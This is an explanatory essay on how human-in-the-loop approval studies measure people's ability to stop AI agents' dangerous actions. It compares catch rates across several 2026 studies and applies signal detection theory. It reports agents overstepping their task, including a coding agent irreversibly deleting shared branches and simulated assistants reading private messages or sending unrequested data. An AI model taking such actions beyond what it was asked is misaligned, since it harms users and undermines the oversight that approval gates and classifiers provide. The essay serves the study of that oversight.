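# Validity threats in human-in-the-loop evaluations of agent safety

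## What an approval study measures

AI agents are programs that use a language model to take actions such as editing files, running commands, sending messages and spending money. Many of them ask a person for permission before a risky step, and companies and lawmakers count on that person as a safeguard. In a human-in-the-loop evaluation, researchers test this safeguard by showing participants an agent's requests, including some that would do harm, and counting how many of the harmful ones they stop. Participants differ from people at work in what they can lose, what they are paid for, what they know about the study, how long they work and how well they know the system. Each difference can raise or lower that count.

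*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the user's own machine and some on a server that the team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of such incidents.

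At an approval gate, the agent shows the user a command and waits for that person, the approver, to allow or refuse it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. The answers depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how familiar the agent was and where the agent was running.

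Many actions never reach a human approver. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the approval gate as a sequence in which deny rules block some actions, allow rules let low-risk ones through, and the approver reviews the rest. If a company loosens its allow rules, the mix of requests the approver sees changes, and the approver's record can change even though the approver is as good as before.

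### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An approver's decision has four possible outcomes. Refusing a dangerous action is a catch, and approving one is a miss. Refusing a safe action is a false refusal, and approving one is a correct approval. Most decisions in ordinary work are correct approvals. The catch rate is the share of reviewed dangerous actions that approvers refuse, and the miss rate is the share they approve. The false refusal rate is the share of reviewed safe actions that approvers refuse.

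The approval rate is a different sort of number. It is the share of all requests, safe or dangerous, that approvers allow. A company can read it straight off its logs, because nobody has to work out which requests were dangerous. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and it is tempting to conclude that they miss nearly everything. That doesn't follow. Here are three imaginary approvers who each see 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous:

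| Approver | Dangerous: refused / approved | Safe: refused / approved | Approval rate | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 / 0 | 20 / 970 | 97% | 100% | 2.0% |
| B | 5 / 5 | 25 / 965 | 97% | 50% | 2.5% |
| C | 0 / 10 | 30 / 960 | 97% | 0% | 3.0% |

A perfect guard and a useless one can have the same approval rate, so interpreting the rate also requires knowing the prevalence, the share of requests that are dangerous. A 97% approval rate guarantees misses only when prevalence is above 3%, because there are then more dangerous requests than refusals.

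Two published studies show a milder version of the same thing. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 20 people a conventional approval prompt, and together they approved 66 of 120 dangerous requests and 110 of 120 safe ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people decide on every action of a simulated assistant. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. The overall approval rate works out to 73% in both studies, but the catch rate was 45% in the first and 60% in the second.

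A catch rate on its own can mislead just as badly, since an approver who refuses everything catches every threat. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that in a browser game about approving an agent's commands, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five of the safe commands. Hossain and colleagues and Yan both pair the catch rate with a false refusal rate for this reason, and a catch rate reported without one deserves some suspicion.

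### How a study runs

An approval study starts by recruiting participants, who vary a good deal from study to study. Hossain and colleagues found 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Yan used UserTesting, a commercial panel, excluded anyone in the software industry, and paid $10 for a session that took about 11 minutes. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of whether people notice when an attacker has compromised their agent, drew 303 participants from Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for studies. It offered €9 an hour for about 40 minutes and accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 98% on their earlier Prolific submissions.

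The instructions determine how alert participants will be. Participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues knew that their job was to approve or deny an agent's proposals, and they did two practice rounds. *Are You Sure?* aimed for blinding, meaning that participants should not know which behaviour the study measures. Its tutorial stressed a natural focus on the task, and each participant got a role and a goal, such as a project manager choosing the best candidate. Participants were asked only at the end, in a neutral question, whether anything had seemed unusual. This study measures noticing rather than refusal at an approval gate, but approval studies designed for blinding face the same problem.

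The agent in an approval study usually follows a script. Yan wrote a day of 18 actions, from the morning inbox through a trip to the airport to the evening's remaining tasks, and every participant saw the same descriptions in one of two orders. The advantage of a script is that differences in the agent's behaviour cannot explain why two people decide differently.

The researchers put planted actions in the script, which are dangerous requests that cannot take effect whatever the participant decides. Seven of Yan's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Hossain and colleagues made six of their 12 requests malicious, and some were hard to spot. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct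 and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent had copied raw invoice rows into the file several steps earlier.

Finally, the software records each decision, often with the time it took and how confident the participant felt. The 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, but these are not independent, because one careless person contributes a dozen of them. Hossain and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis. Their new interface, which spells out the combined consequence of the agent's steps, had a miss rate of 24.2%, against 32.5% for a plain log containing the same facts. After adjustment, the new interface did better by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. A study of ordinary size can therefore fail to show even which interface has the lower miss rate.

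Real decisions depend on numbers like these. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the EU's AI Act relies on human oversight as a main way of reducing risk, which assumes that the oversight is effective. Companies also use the results to choose a product's default settings. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a classifier takes over most approvals, the default for Claude Code on several subscription plans, partly because paid testers had approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

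The human number matters because the classifier makes mistakes too. In an earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and it blocked 0.4% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic wrote that this was a clear improvement for someone who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully. The case for the classifier therefore depends on how carefully people actually review actions, which an approval study is supposed to measure.

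### Three kinds of validity

Internal validity is the degree to which a difference between two groups in a study comes only from what the researchers varied. Construct validity is the degree to which the recorded number measures what it is meant to measure, which here is a person's ability and readiness to stop dangerous actions. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. The ranking of two designs can hold elsewhere even when the level measured for either design does not.

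Random assignment addresses many threats to internal validity. Yan randomly assigned the initial participants to conditions but later recruited more people for only one condition, and therefore also reported results for the original random sample alone.

Construct validity gets less attention than it should, and the problem lies in what counts as "dangerous". Yan's catch rate of 59.6% averages over very different actions. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Both count as overreach, because the label depends on whether the task required the action. But approving the phone call is hardly a failure of oversight, since the person may simply have liked the idea.

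Experts' labels don't settle which actions are risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that reviewers of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which ones were risky, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When reviewers disagree that much, some of the "misses" a study counts will be differences of opinion.

The other half of the construct, what the person is doing while deciding, is just as hard to measure. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, although their detection of defects varied a lot. Measuring activity or confidence instead of defects caught would therefore have given the wrong answer. Refusals are also ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues recommend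 that permission systems distinguish refusing a single action from refusing a whole approach, and refusing the approach may have nothing to do with danger.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A catch rate depends on both how well the approver can tell dangerous actions from safe ones and how suspicious she has to be before she says no. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, measures the two separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems in general as a signal detection task.

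The model is simple. Every request strikes the approver as suspicious to some degree, x. Safe requests scatter around an average of 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Dangerous requests scatter in a curve of the same width around a higher average, and the distance between the averages is the sensitivity, d′. The approver refuses whenever x exceeds her decision threshold, t. If Φ(z) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

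catch rate = Φ(d′ − t) and false refusal rate = Φ(−t).

Running this backwards gives d′ from the two measured rates: d′ = Φ⁻¹(catch rate) − Φ⁻¹(false refusal rate).

The counts from Hossain and colleagues show what this buys. With the conventional prompt, participants caught 45% and falsely refused 8.3%, which gives a d′ of about 1.26. With the new interface they caught 75.8% and falsely refused 14.2%, for a d′ of about 1.77. So people really did tell the requests apart better, but they had also become readier to refuse. Had they kept their false refusals at 8.3% with the higher d′, they would have missed about 35% of the dangerous requests instead of 24%. (This pools all the participants in a group, which is crude.)

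Where should the threshold be? Suppose a request looks suspicious to degree x. If it is dangerous, refusing it earns the value of a catch and avoids the cost of a miss. If it is safe, refusing it gives up the value of a correct approval and incurs the cost of a false refusal. Weigh both by their probabilities, apply Bayes' rule, and the best policy is to refuse whenever the likelihood ratio (how many times more often a dangerous action looks this suspicious than a safe one does) exceeds

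β = [P(safe) / P(dangerous)] × [(value of a correct approval + cost of a false refusal) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)].

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses this formula for people who check AI-assisted work. In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) instead find the optimum by calculating the expected value of every possible threshold and choosing the one with the highest.

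If the approver has a d′ of 2, the two equal bell curves are two standard deviations apart. The likelihood ratio at x is then e^(2x − 2), so the best threshold is t = 1 + (ln β)/2.

| Situation | β | Best threshold t | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of requests dangerous, equal payoffs | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% dangerous, equal payoffs | 99 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
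| 1% dangerous, a miss costs 100 times a false refusal | 0.99 | 0.99 | 84% | 16% |

Every row describes the same approver, with the same skill and attention. Suppose she catches 84% of dangerous requests in a study where half the requests are dangerous. At a workplace where one in a hundred is dangerous, she would catch about 10% if she behaved ideally given those payoffs. Out of 10,000 workplace requests, 100 of them dangerous, she would make about 95 mistakes, compared with 100 for someone who approved everything without looking. If she kept her threshold from the study, she would make nearly 1,600 mistakes, almost all of them false refusals.

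The last row assumes that the value of a catch, relative to that of a correct approval, also grows a hundredfold. If only the penalty for a miss grows and the other three payoffs stay equal, β is 1.96 and the catch rate falls back to about 75%. At an 84% catch rate, roughly one refusal in 20 stops something dangerous, and the other 19 hold up legitimate work. Few people would probably put up with such an agent for long, even if the payoffs justified it.

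All of this assumes quite a lot:

- Suspicion varies along a single scale, and the two bell curves have the same width.
- Sensitivity and threshold stay put during the session, and sensitivity does not change when prevalence does.
- The approver knows the prevalence and the payoffs and picks the threshold that is best on average.

Real approvers depart from the last of these in a known direction. Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, summarise earlier experiments in which people moved their thresholds less than they should have, and fell further short when rewards changed than when prevalence did. The drop from 84% to 10% is therefore best read as what the model prescribes. A real person's figure would probably fall less, and also recover less when the stakes rose.

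Using a single d′ for all requests is also a simplification. The prompt "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes. If the screen shows only the command, a harmful script and a harmless one look identical, so sensitivity for that request is close to zero however good the approver is.

### Where the threats enter the model

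Stakes and pay affect the approver's threshold through the payoffs. At work the approver usually wants the job done because she is both user and overseer, a double role that Mitchell and colleagues describe. A false refusal therefore sets her back immediately, and a miss may do her serious harm later. A participant on a flat fee loses nothing either way. With all four payoffs at zero, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the model no longer fixes a threshold. The participant's threshold will then depend on something else, perhaps a wish to finish quickly or to look careful.

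Planting dangerous requests raises their prevalence, and when they make up half or a third of the total, reviewers have reason to set a low threshold for refusing. The worked example gives an idea of how much that alone could inflate a catch rate. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own even split and ask for studies that vary the proportion. Expertise should mainly affect d′, because someone who knows the codebase can see that a branch belongs to a colleague. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists gaps in training, along with lapses of attention and motivation, among the things that make people worse at picking up the relevant cues.

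Fatigue and the awareness of being studied are harder to classify, since either could change sensitivity, the threshold, or both. Suppose an approver starts the day catching 84% of unsafe actions and refusing 16% of safe ones, and by evening catches only half of the unsafe ones. If her threshold has risen from 1 to 2, she will now refuse only about 2% of safe actions. If her sensitivity (d′) has fallen from 2 to 1 and her threshold hasn't changed, she will still refuse 16%. A reminder of the harm a miss can do might lower a raised threshold, while lost sensitivity calls for a break or a clearer display.

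Researchers cannot tell these apart from the catch rate alone, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue about laboratory studies of sustained attention in *Beyond detection rate*. They add that even measuring the false refusal rate does not help if it starts near zero, because it has no room to fall. Small counts make the problem worse, because an approver who catches every planted action, or none, has an infinite calculated d′. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds half a catch to the number of catches and one to the number of dangerous items. This helps when each person sees six planted actions. With only one, the corrected catch rate can only be 25% or 75%, so researchers have to pool data across people to learn anything about sensitivity.

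## How catch rates differ from one agent study to the next

Four studies from 2026 measured how often people stop an AI agent's dangerous actions. In one, participants caught 13.6% of the dangerous actions, while in another, participants using the best of four interfaces caught 75.8%. Someone who read only one of these two studies would think approval gates are nearly useless or that they work fairly well, depending on which one they read.

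### A dangerous prompt nobody expected

The lowest catch rate comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not in their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command could do no harm.

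Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the 13.6% is an average over sessions that had run for different lengths of time.

Anthropic also ran its auto mode classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had let through. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is discouraging if human review is meant to catch what an automatic check misses. Still, a person who saw only the classifier's borderline cases would have far fewer prompts to read, and might read them better.

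Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether some testers are more likely than others to catch one. Every tester may have had roughly a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or one tester in seven may read every prompt and never miss while the rest never look. Both would produce about 143 catches, but they call for different remedies. A company could find its careful readers and route risky approvals to them, but this would help only in the second case.

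### Precise, and possibly wrong

How much of the 13.6% is luck? For a share p measured on n people, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053) ≈ 0.0106.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about two percentage points, to each side, so it runs from 11.5% to 15.7%. The calculation is unusually simple because each tester made exactly one decision.

The interval covers only random error, though. If the vendor drew another 1,053 testers from the same pool and ran the same sessions, the new figure would probably be within a few points of the old one. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, calls this kind of error imprecision and distinguishes it from bias, a systematic error that would make repetitions of a study reach the wrong answer on average. A larger sample reduces only imprecision. With 100,000 testers, the margin would shrink to about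 0.2 points, but any difference between testers and people at work would stay the same.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers working on their own code would catch 40% of the same commands. The study's estimate would then be 26 points off for those developers, more than twelve times its margin of error, and no one could tell from the study's data.

It is also unclear which way the error would go. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than people at work, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Real users may not be more careful than the testers, since they report some lax habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% also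 said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The survey asked about habits and did not test anyone, so it gives no catch rate, but its results make the 13.6% figure harder to dismiss as an artefact of bored testers.

### People who were looking for danger

In the other three studies, participants knew their job was to judge an agent's actions, and they caught far more of the dangerous ones.

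The largest of the three is a game, scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, which invited readers to test how well they could tell dangerous commands from benign ones under time pressure. In each 60-second round, players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. They lose points for approving a threat or blocking a safe command, and either error also freezes the game for a couple of seconds. scalex.dev later published results from over 40,000 rounds and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66.3% of them. A typical round had only about ten decisions, three or four of them on threats, and 7% of players approved every prompt.

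With that many rounds, sampling error is a fraction of a percentage point, but the figure is still hard to generalize to other people. The players chose to take part, probably mostly because a game about permission fatigue appealed to them. The total also counts rounds rather than people, so anyone who played five times to improve their score is counted five times.

On the forum Hacker News, players also disputed the game's labels. Some questioned whether several of the "dangerous" commands were dangerous, and others objected to commands that the game treated as safe. In *Continue?*, the game's author, Wirbelwind, accepted one of those objections and said the command would move to a category of threats. Refusing that command would then count as a catch instead of a false refusal.

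The 80 unpaid volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues had more time, about 20 minutes for 12 decisions, and half of the requests they saw were malicious. Groups of 20 used four different approval screens, each of which gave more help than the one before. The first was the conventional prompt, with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the call, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a complete log of the agent's steps, and the fourth arranged those same facts around the action's combined consequence. The sensitivity figures below come from the pooled counts:

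| Screen | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 33.2 s |

No one was paid, and the recruitment, requests and prevalence were the same for every screen, so a change of screen went with a difference of about 31 points in the catch rate. Most of that difference came from giving people the information at all. With 20 people per screen, these figures are far less certain than Anthropic's. The better screens also took more effort. Participants rated their workload at about 43 out of 100 with the fourth screen and 27 with the first.

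Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which were overreach. In the instructions, Yan compared the job to supervising a new assistant and told participants that there were no right or wrong answers. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 overreach requests they saw, or 40.3%, for a catch rate of about 60%.

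The other participants had help but did no better at stopping overreach. For 44 of them, a model approved eight required actions by itself and referred the other ten actions, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. This group approved 46.1% of the overreach actions, which differed from the first group's rate by little enough to be chance. The last 35 participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. Yan had left open whether such rules would protect people better, but this group stopped about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an overreach action, they approved it two times in three.

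One detail of the procedure makes the 60% hard to interpret. Before the simulated day, every participant answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. Five of these described an assistant doing something unrequested, such as reading private messages or buying an optional extra, and they anticipated every overreach action but one of the seven, the phone call to the airport. Among people who decided on every action, 88% approved the phone call, while approval of the other six ranged from 21% to 35%. Perhaps the questions had put participants on guard against those six. But the phone call was also the most harmless of the seven actions, so perhaps people just didn't mind it. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

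### The four studies side by side

For Hossain and colleagues, the table gives the range across all four screens, while for Yan it covers only the people who decided on every action.

| | Anthropic | scalex.dev | Hossain and colleagues | Yan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 professional testers | Anyone who opened the game; over 40,000 rounds | 80 volunteers from social media | 34 people from outside software |
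| Pay | Paid, amount not given | None | None | $10 |
| Instructions | A coding study; no word on what it measured | Tell dangerous commands from benign ones | Approve or deny an agent's proposals | Make decisions as if supervising a new assistant |
| Prevalence | One planted prompt per session | About 34% | 50% | 39% |
| Session length | Not given in minutes; some testers saw over 50 prompts | 60 seconds, about 10 decisions | About 20 minutes, 12 decisions | About 11 minutes, 18 decisions |
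| Consequence of a miss | None | Lost points and a short freeze | None | None |
| What counted as dangerous | A clearly dangerous command | A command that the author had labelled a threat | A request that broke the user's restrictions | An action that the task did not call for |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 66.3% | 45.0% to 75.8% | About 60% |
| False refusal rate | Not given | No overall figure | 8.3% to 14.2% | 5.9% |

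The table can't show why catch rates differ between studies, because every pair of columns differs in more than one row. The catch rate was 53 points higher in the game than in Anthropic's study, but the people, pay, instructions, prevalence, time pressure, consequences and commands also differed. Any of these could account for most of the increase, and some may have lowered the catch rate while the others more than made up for it.

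Comparing studies on a single row can be badly misleading. For example, faster decisions went with higher catch rates across studies. Players of the game had about six seconds for each decision and caught 66%, Yan's participants took about eight seconds on average and caught 60%, and the volunteers with the conventional prompt took a median of 16 seconds and caught 45%. But within the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where far less else varied, the slower screens went with more catches.

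Signal detection theory predicts that people refuse more readily when danger is more common. Anthropic's study fits this prediction, with the lowest prevalence of danger and the lowest catch rate. But across the other three studies, using the volunteers' results with the conventional prompt, the catch rate falls from 66% to 60% to 45% as prevalence rises from 34% to 39% to 50%. The studies differ in too many other ways for either result to count as evidence for or against the theory.

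Pay does not explain the differences in catch rates, since the two paid studies have rates of 14% and 60%. The rates do line up with what participants knew. People with no warning caught the least, and people whom the game told outright to look for danger caught more than anyone using a comparably simple prompt. This looks like a promising lead, but no more than that, because with four studies and at least seven differences between them, at least one difference was likely to match the catch rates by chance. For medical trials, *Mistakes in subgroups analyses* describes a difference between two groups of studies as observational, not causal, because nobody assigned the studies to their groups at random.

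Even if all other conditions matched, catch rates would not be comparable between studies whose dangerous actions differed in difficulty. In the game, players missed 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands but missed the single hardest one 64.7% of the time. A designer who used only the first kind would have reported a catch rate of 88%, and one who used only the hardest command would have reported 35%, even with equally good players. Yan's data show a smaller effect of the same kind, with the catch rate rising from about 60% to 68% when the phone call is left out.

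However, difficulty alone is a poor explanation for Anthropic's low catch rate. The company described its planted commands as clearly dangerous, whereas four of the six malicious requests in the volunteers' study looked harmless unless one knew what the agent had done several steps earlier. Anthropic's study seems to have had the easiest material but had the lowest catch rate, so something else must have lowered the rate considerably.

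A higher threshold for refusing could have lowered the testers' catch rate without any loss of skill. Anthropic does not report how often its testers refused safe prompts. If they refused about 1% of them, their sensitivity was roughly 1.2, close to the volunteers' with the conventional prompt, and the gap between 13.6% and 45% would come almost entirely from how suspicious something had to look before people refused it. If they refused 13.6% of the safe prompts as well, their sensitivity was zero and they were refusing at random. A warning might help in the first case, but in the second the testers would need a better screen or more knowledge of what the commands do.

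Averaging the four studies doesn't resolve these differences. A plain average, using the conventional-prompt result for the volunteer study, is 46%. Weighting by the number of dangerous actions gives 66%, because most of those actions come from the game. Dropping the game and counting each person once gives 16%. Cochrane's *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (2026) cautions that pooled results can be very misleading when reviewers have not first decided what question they are asking and which studies can answer it. Here reviewers would have to specify the people, the screen and the kind of danger, which would leave at most one study to average.

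### How Anthropic used its result

Anthropic disclosed the main limits of its study in the article reporting it: the testers worked in a special environment, they knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command could not run. In the same article, the company used the result to support making auto mode the default, and called auto mode safer than the way a typical user engages with permission prompts. The disclosed limits are reasons to be careful about generalizing from the testers to users.

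The result lost qualifications as it was repeated. The article's text calls the participants professional testers, while the caption of the chart that Anthropic published with it calls them paid developers. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, which describes how customers use the feature, reports only that the classifier caught more dangerous actions than "developers" did when they clicked through prompts by hand. It does not mention that these developers were unfamiliar with the code and had nothing at stake.

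This may matter less for the decision than it seems. The classifier is preferable on commands like these as long as users catch fewer than 89% of them, and users' true catch rate could be three or four times the measured 13.6% without changing the ranking. Anthropic also had other evidence, including attacks staged by outside firms and an analysis of real sessions. It had other motives too, since it reports that business customers on auto mode ship about 25% more code changes.

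The ranking is less certain for dangers that are harder to see. The 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands, and the classifier had earlier scored somewhat lower, at 83%, on 52 real cases of overstepping. Some approvers with a well-designed approval screen and a stake in the outcome might come close to that. The study can't show whether they would, because it tested neither subtle requests nor people with such a stake.

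Auto mode also keeps a human approver. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent may ask the user to approve it, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company's customers depend on. The 13.6% figure is weak evidence of how well that review works, because a person checking one change to a live system knows what she is looking for and how much harm a missed problem could do, and the testers knew neither.

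## Consequences and pay

A developer who lets an agent delete the wrong branch may spend the next day restoring it. If she refuses a harmless deletion, she has to do the job herself or explain to the agent what she wants. Participants in most approval studies face neither consequence. The files are fake, nobody needs the task done, and participants receive the same fee whatever they decide.

Removing the loss from a wrong approval should make participants too lax, because carelessness then has no consequences for them. They should become too strict if the loss from a wrong refusal is removed, because they can refuse anything that looks odd without giving up a result they need. The fee can make them more lax or more strict, depending on what the researchers pay for.

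In the threshold formula, what matters is the ratio of the losses. Take an approver with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 who sees one dangerous request in ten. At work a miss costs her $90 and a false refusal costs her $10, and being right earns her nothing extra. In a laboratory she may feel only part of each loss:

| What the approver feels | β | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses in full, as at work | 1 | 84% | 16% |
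| A tenth of the loss from a miss, all of the loss from a false refusal | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |
| All of the loss from a miss, a tenth of the loss from a false refusal | 0.1 | 98% | 56% |
| A tenth of both | 1 | 84% | 16% |

In the last row, the laboratory shrinks both losses equally, which leaves the best threshold unchanged because the threshold depends on the ratio of the losses. The catch rate may still fall, since the size of the losses affects effort, and a person with little at stake may not bother to read the request, which lowers her sensitivity. Nobody can tell from a study's description which row it resembles, so knowing that participants had nothing at stake is not enough to conclude that the measured catch rate is too low.

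### Something to lose

The best-known attempt to isolate the effect of the loss from a wrong approval is a study of online banking. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) recruited 67 customers of one bank around the Harvard campus, paid them $25 each and asked them to look up a few facts on the bank's website. Nineteen played the role of a doctor and logged in to a test account. Another 20 played the same role but also read that the doctor wanted to keep his password safe. The remaining 28 used their own accounts.

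The signs of an attack became more obvious over the last three tasks. First the browser stopped showing that the connection was encrypted. Then a maintenance notice replaced the picture the bank shows each customer to prove the site is genuine. Finally a full-page warning advised the participant not to continue. Typing the password anyway corresponds to approving a dangerous action, and withholding it corresponds to catching one. The counts of people who withheld it are below. They cover fewer than 67 people because the researchers excluded anyone whose behaviour they could not verify.

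| Sign of an attack | Played the doctor | Played the doctor, with security paragraph | Used own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of encryption | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 27 |
| Picture missing | 0 of 18 | 0 of 17 | 2 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 18 (44%) | 5 of 17 (29%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |

After the warning, 64% of the people using their own accounts withheld their passwords, against 37% of all the role-players. The two groups also differed significantly on a score that combines the three signs (P = 0.037). This is weaker evidence that role-playing makes people careless than researchers often assume, because half of the role-players had also read different instructions. The fairer comparison is with the 18 role-players who had not, and it reduces the gap after the warning to 19 points. A simple 95% interval for that gap runs from 11 points in the opposite direction to 50 points,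 and the difference in scores was not significant (P = 0.184). The difference is in the expected direction, but the groups are too small to show how much real stakes change behavior.

If the security paragraph had any effect, it seems to have backfired, though this could be due to chance. Schechter and colleagues also suggest that the extra text about the doctor may have made the task feel even more like role-playing.

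In the first two rows, all 27 people who were risking their own bank accounts typed their passwords when the signs of encryption disappeared, and 23 of 25 did so when the picture was missing. Real stakes can change how a person responds to a sign only if she has noticed and understood it. At an approval gate, they would probably help most with a plainly destructive command, and less with a request to send an innocent-looking report.csv that contains the wrong data.

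Participants who used their own accounts took a real risk if they ignored a warning, but they had little to lose by abandoning the task. A customer whose bill is due tomorrow has a reason to click past a warning, while these participants were only looking up whether the date of a bank statement was odd or even. The $25 fee, however, may have encouraged them to continue. The researchers told participants that they could stop at any time and keep the money, but acknowledge that some may have felt obliged to finish. In *Commentary on new usable security research*, Patrick argues that the study overestimates how often people ignore such signs in real life, because its design rests on a misunderstanding of the psychology of taking part in research.

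The study also cannot show whether the own-account group was more discerning or just more willing to refuse, because no participant saw a harmless version of the full-page warning. It therefore has no false refusal rate to compare with its catches.

The method is still worth copying. A program on the laptop altered the pages that participants saw, while the connection to the bank stayed encrypted. The researchers' ethical rule was to deceive people only into believing they were less safe than they were. A planted action follows the same rule if it appears to endanger the approver's own files but cannot affect them.

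Schechter and colleagues think role-playing may still work for comparing two security mechanisms, provided that both groups play the same role. This is reasonable for approval screens too, but a study with invented files could miss the advantage of a screen that spells out the harm an action would do, because such a screen might help only people who care about the harm.

### Having to explain a mistake

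Few employers would make a developer pay for a branch she let an agent delete. She is more likely to have to explain the decision to her colleagues. Psychologists call this accountability and have tested whether it makes people check automated systems more carefully.

People who oversee automation have room to improve. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a set of simulated flying tasks. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the researchers had told them that the instruments, unlike the aid, were always right. Relying on automated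 cues instead of checking for oneself is known as automation bias.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that accountability reduced automation bias, both when the automation missed events and when it gave wrong instructions, according to *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019). Wilkins could find only one other published study of accountability in people working with automation. The effect may be largest where the automation is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

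Professionals reacted differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran flight scenarios with pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did perform better. Perhaps pilots, unlike students, already feel accountable before the experiment, so an experimenter can add little. But the link between felt accountability and performance is only a correlation, found after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable.

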